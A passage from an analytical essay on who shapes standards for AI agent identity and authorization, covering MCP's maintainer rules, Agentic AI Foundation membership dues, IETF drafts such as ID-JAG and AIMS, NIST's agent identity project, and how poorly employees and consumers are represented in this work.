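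Only a Lead Maintainer can propose an amendment to those rules. The amendment then needs approval from two-thirds of the Core Maintainers and from LF Projects, a company that belongs to the Linux Foundation. In December 2026 there were eight Core Maintainers, including the two leads, so an amendment needed six votes. Even if all six who weren't leads wanted to limit the veto, they couldn't bring the question to a vote unless a lead proposed it.

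Both leads have ties to Anthropic. David Soria Parra helped create MCP there, and Den Delimarsky, who became the second lead in April, works there now. According to the announcement of that appointment (Model Context Protocol, 2026), Delimarsky co-wrote the authorization specification and previously worked at Microsoft. Clare Liguori of Amazon Web Services became a Core Maintainer at the same time. Maintainers hold their seats as individuals and keep them when they change jobs, so no company owns a seat, but the balance between companies can change without a vote.

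### What the Agentic AI Foundation's dues buy

MCP belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation formed on 9 December 2025. Companies pay to join, and the amount affects how much say they have in running it. The Agentic AI Foundation lists these dues for organizations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Dues | Say in running the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum, limited to eight | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
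| Gold | $200,000 | Can nominate someone for election to a shared board seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, by number of employees | Can join working groups and nominate people to committees |
| Associate | Free, for approved nonprofits, universities and governments | No vote and no board seat |

All eight Platinum places in the Agentic AI Foundation are taken. At its launch, the foundation named the holders as Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

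The day after the launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a W3C mailing list that this looked like "a pay for access model". Cornejo (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, replied with links to the fees of W3C and another foundation, Eclipse, and said that such fees mostly pay administrative salaries. Both points are reasonable, but the dues don't buy votes on the MCP specification. The board decides on budgets, investments, members and new projects, while MCP keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction (Model Context Protocol, 2025). A company that wants to change a consent rule in MCP would therefore do better to employ a respected maintainer than to buy a Platinum membership.

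### How a document becomes binding

None of these organizations can force anyone to follow its documents. A specification becomes binding when a company promises a customer that its product conforms, when a government requires it in a contract, or when a popular product works only with services that support it. After Anthropic made Enterprise-Managed Authorization generally available in Claude, WorkOS published a guide telling developers that their MCP server "needs a new grant". No law or finished IETF standard required the grant, but developers who wanted business from Claude customers using the feature had a strong reason to add it.

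A buyer who asks only for conformance to a standard gets what it requires (MUST), but not necessarily what it recommends (SHOULD). The buyer has to ask separately for the recommended list of connected applications or for a prompt before each payment, and a consumer choosing an assistant usually can't negotiate.

### The authors and their employers

The following documents all deal with agents' identity or authority, and their authors' employers or publishers are known:

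| Document | Employer or publisher | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID-JAG, by Parecki and colleagues | Okta, Ping Identity, and one independent author | Working group draft | May 2026 |
| AIMS, by Kasselman and colleagues | AWS, Defakto Security, Okta, OpenAI, Ping Identity, Zscaler | Working group draft, adopted after this version | July 2026 |
| Workload Authorization Grant, first posted by Carleton | Anthropic, joined later by Defakto Security, Okta, OpenAI and Ping Identity | Individual draft | November 2026 |
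| WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents, by Ni and Liu | Huawei | Individual draft | 2026 |
| Agent Authorization use cases, by Chen and colleagues | China Mobile, Huawei and others | Individual draft | 2026 |
| Agent Operation Authorization, by Liu and colleagues | Alibaba, Cisco | Individual draft | 2026 |
| AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework, by Xue | Alibaba | Individual draft | July 2026 |
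| OAuth 2.0 Extension, by Senarath and Dissanayaka | WSO2 | Expired individual draft | August 2025 |
| AP2, version 0.2 | Google | Industry specification, passed to the FIDO Alliance | April 2026 |
| Identity Management for Agentic AI, edited by South | OpenID Foundation | White paper | October 2025 |

Okta and Ping Identity, which both sell sign-in services, are listed on three of the eight IETF drafts, including both that working groups have adopted. They are listed because Aaron Parecki of Okta and Brian Campbell of Ping Identity co-wrote all three. Cloud and security companies and AI laboratories are listed with them on AIMS and the Workload Authorization Grant.

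Employees of Alibaba, China Mobile and Huawei worked on four of the eight drafts, all of which are individual drafts. Ni and Liu suggested using the WIMSE group's standards for agents before AIMS came to the group, but the group adopted AIMS. Several people who wrote AIMS had helped write the standards it combines, and they had support from six companies, so the group's choice doesn't show bias against Chinese companies.

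The table also leaves out several individual drafts, such as those by Cruz, Kumar and Reece, so it can't measure who is active at the IETF. It doesn't include people who changed a draft by objecting to it on a mailing list or in a meeting. Once a working group adopts a draft, its authors are supposed to write down what the group agrees, including changes they argued against.

IETF participants also act as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and Carleton states that the Workload Authorization Grant "does not represent a position or roadmap of the author's employer". I think we can accept that statement and still expect employers to influence the work, because they pay for the time, and an engineer who spends all day connecting agents to business software will naturally write about the problems that come up there.

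### ID-JAG from Okta to MCP

ID-JAG shows how a proposal can move between these organizations. Okta promotes it as Cross App Access. The approach suits Okta's business because every connection goes through an identity provider, and it also solves a problem for employers.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | Parecki and Karl McGuinness propose the mechanism in an individual IETF draft |
| May 2025 | The idea is on the program of an MCP developers' summit |
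| 2 July 2025 | Parecki posts revision 05, with Campbell as a third author |
| 25 August 2025 | The OAuth working group opens its call for adoption |
| 8 September 2025 | Parecki announces that the group has adopted the draft |
| 21 May 2026 | The working group draft reaches revision 04 |
| 16 June 2026 | MCP charters an interest group on adopting the mechanism |
| 18 June 2026 | MCP's maintainers declare their extension stable |
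| 27 August 2026 | NIST lists ID-JAG among emerging standards for agents |

*Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki and McGuinness, 2024) described a general method for one application to get access to another company's service. Parecki was at Okta, and McGuinness was listed as independent. The draft went through at least five revisions before the working group considered adopting it, according to the document history for *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant* (Parecki, Campbell and McGuinness, 2025).

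Two weeks passed between the call for adoption and the announcement. Parecki (2025) called the draft "official" for the first time and said the group now agreed the problem was worth solving, but warned that an RFC was still some way off. The draft kept changing, growing from 58 pages in April 2026 to 65 in May, less than a month before an MCP extension based on it was declared stable.

In the abstract of their proposal, Model Context Protocol (MCP) contributors write that users no longer have to connect and authorize each service manually, while administrators gain "visibility and control" over which MCP servers people can use. The proposal cites a complete working implementation and others in progress with partners, which is good evidence that the mechanism works but doesn't show whether employees understood what their assistants could now access.

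Some of the same people worked on both the IETF and MCP standards. Parecki, who co-wrote the IETF draft, runs the MCP interest group with Paul Carleton. Carleton works at Anthropic, is a Core Maintainer of MCP, and wrote the first version of the Workload Authorization Grant for the IETF. The interest group collects reports about products that fail to work together and passes problems on to the extension's maintainers.

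This overlap has advantages. Someone who knows both documents can spot a contradiction before developers build it into products. The overlap can also make a rule stricter. For example, a proposed MCP extension recommends that a server rely only on signing keys that belong to a single customer. Carleton cites that recommendation and deliberately goes further by making a separate issuer for each customer a MUST.

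The disadvantage is that a second organization's approval is less of an independent check than it seems. MCP and the OAuth group share some authors, so when MCP accepts a mechanism that the OAuth group has adopted, a blind spot those authors have, about employees for example, could easily pass through both, even though many other people took part in each.

Okta also hasn't been able to keep the mechanism to itself. Because the draft is public, the Keycloak developers could build an open-source version without Okta's permission.

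### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) doesn't write OAuth or MCP, but it can influence which standards organizations use. It began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing agents. A separate NIST center published a concept paper on agent identity in February and accepted comments for eight weeks.

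*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a project to demonstrate existing standards with commercially available products. It lists MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, along with standards for managing accounts and access rules. Several of its questions directly concern human oversight, including how to tie an agent's identity to a person's so that the person can approve the agent's actions, and how to trace an action back to a human authorization.

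The project starts with businesses, where an organization can more easily see and control its agents. Its suggested uses include managing calendars, so the employee's assistant would fit well. The travel company's agent might not fit, because Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase. They say later phases could cover agents that belong to individuals or deal with the public.

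NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post about bad practices that agents are bringing back, shares two authors with the paper and draws on the public comments. It recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. If an agent uses a person's password instead, nobody can establish who did what.

They are more skeptical about asking people for approval. They write that relying on it too heavily creates "a severe risk of consent fatigue", and compare it to attacks in which someone sends a victim sign-in prompts until the victim accepts one. Like South, they give no measurements for agents. They suggest tighter permissions and plans that a person approves in advance, and acknowledge that standards for how often to ask may not exist.

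NIST also concedes that consumers are a harder case, but describes the difficulty from a company's side. Businesses have little control over a consumer's agent and may mistake it for a human. A consumer might describe a different problem, such as not knowing what the agent has agreed to or how to stop it.

On 27 October, Booth (2026), with Fisher, Ryan Galluzzo and Tom Clancy, published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post promised in August, on the principles behind a durable design. Tenets in a NIST blog post don't bind anyone, and neither would the practice guide the project plans to produce. They would gain force if a federal agency or a large company wrote them into its contracts, which seems plausible because buyers often look to NIST when they don't want to write security requirements themselves.

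### Who comments

Some of the public comments on NIST's work came from the industry it would guide. A submission published by the OpenID Foundation (2026) compares letting an agent log in as a person to giving someone else your password. It also reports that private equity firms have let assistants sign in to email and document systems this way.

Two cybersecurity and identity coalitions also asked NIST to help connect agents to people. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's summary of their comments, businesses need to distinguish human customers, authorized agents and malicious bots, and need standards that bind an agent to "the human who has granted it authority".

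That would help with accountability, including in the dispute over the $340 suite. But linking an agent to a person mostly helps the business, which learns whom to serve, block or bill. It doesn't give the person a list of what the agent has done or a way to withdraw permission. A consumer group might support the link and ask for both in return.

The replies under NIST's August post are a small and unrepresentative sample, but at least four come from people promoting their own company, product or technical paper. Nobody writes as a consumer, or as an employee whose employer has given an agent access to their accounts. One commenter does point out that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access, a problem that would matter to both groups.

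The Agentic AI Foundation has made some effort to include other groups. In May 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members* (2026) put total membership at 190 organizations. The 43 new members included twelve Associates, among them Consumer Reports, several universities, the government of New South Wales and the US Army. Consumer Reports is the only consumer organization among the 43, and none is a trade union or civil liberties group. As an Associate, Consumer Reports pays nothing and can propose a working group, but has no vote.

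People who never use the agent are even harder to represent. The colleagues and clients in the employee's calendar don't know that her assistant is reading about them, so they have no reason to follow an OAuth discussion. Chen and colleagues do mention such people in their draft. Vendors' employees have still written protections for people who take no part in the discussions, including the MCP rule that an application must show the exact command before a one-click installation and Hardt's rule that a person must be able to tell an agent's words from a service's.

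### Open lists, running code and their costs

Supporters of this system can point out that anyone can read the IETF's drafts and mailing lists for free, and anyone can object. When Brooks asked on a list how participants in the AUDIT proposal would prove their identities, Kühlewind responded in the same thread by adding a sentence to the proposed charter. A private company's product team probably wouldn't respond to a stranger that way in public.

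IETF participants also put a lot of weight on running code. Working software is a valuable test because a rule can look reasonable on paper and fail when two companies try to connect their products. Adoption is another test, since nobody has to use a bad standard. The large number of expired drafts suggests that many proposals fail this test without doing much harm.

These tests depend on who runs the code and who adopts it. If an administrator buys an assistant for 2,000 employees, the purchase counts as adoption even if most of them dislike how it connects to their accounts. Developers also quickly notice when a token doesn't work, because the product breaks, but they may not notice a confusing consent screen, because the product keeps working.

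Taking part in standards work takes time, even when anyone can join. The MCP interest group on administrator approval has no formal membership and is open to anyone, but its 45-minute calls every two weeks add up to almost 20 hours a year, not counting time spent reading drafts. It is also only one group. Flanagan finds that new groups and specifications on AI seem to appear almost weekly, and names ISO, IEEE, OASIS and the ITU among the other organizations involved. An identity company can assign several engineers to this work, while a consumer organization with one technical expert would be able to attend only a few of the meetings.

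In its charter, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) interest group particularly seeks the experience of identity providers, AI application developers and MCP server operators. The charter lists administrators' consent, token lifetimes and account setup as subjects for discussion, but doesn't mention what employees see. Employees can join and raise the subject themselves, though few will know the group exists.

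Standards groups also often declare policy out of scope. AIMS leaves out the rules for what an agent may do, and the proposed AUDIT group wouldn't define auditing policies. This is reasonable, because protocol engineers have no authority to decide how an employer should treat its staff, and they would probably never finish if they tried. Flanagan describes an IETF group on AI and web content that works only on how publishers state their preferences. It excludes enforcement and leaves the authentication of web crawlers to another IETF group, which makes both groups' work more manageable.

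Some decisions that standards describe as policy have a default built into the protocol. ID-JAG lets an administrator connect an assistant to an employee's calendar without requiring anyone to tell the employee. It could recommend that the application notify the employee without settling whether employers should make such connections. While ID-JAG remains a draft, anyone on the OAuth mailing list can propose adding that recommendation.
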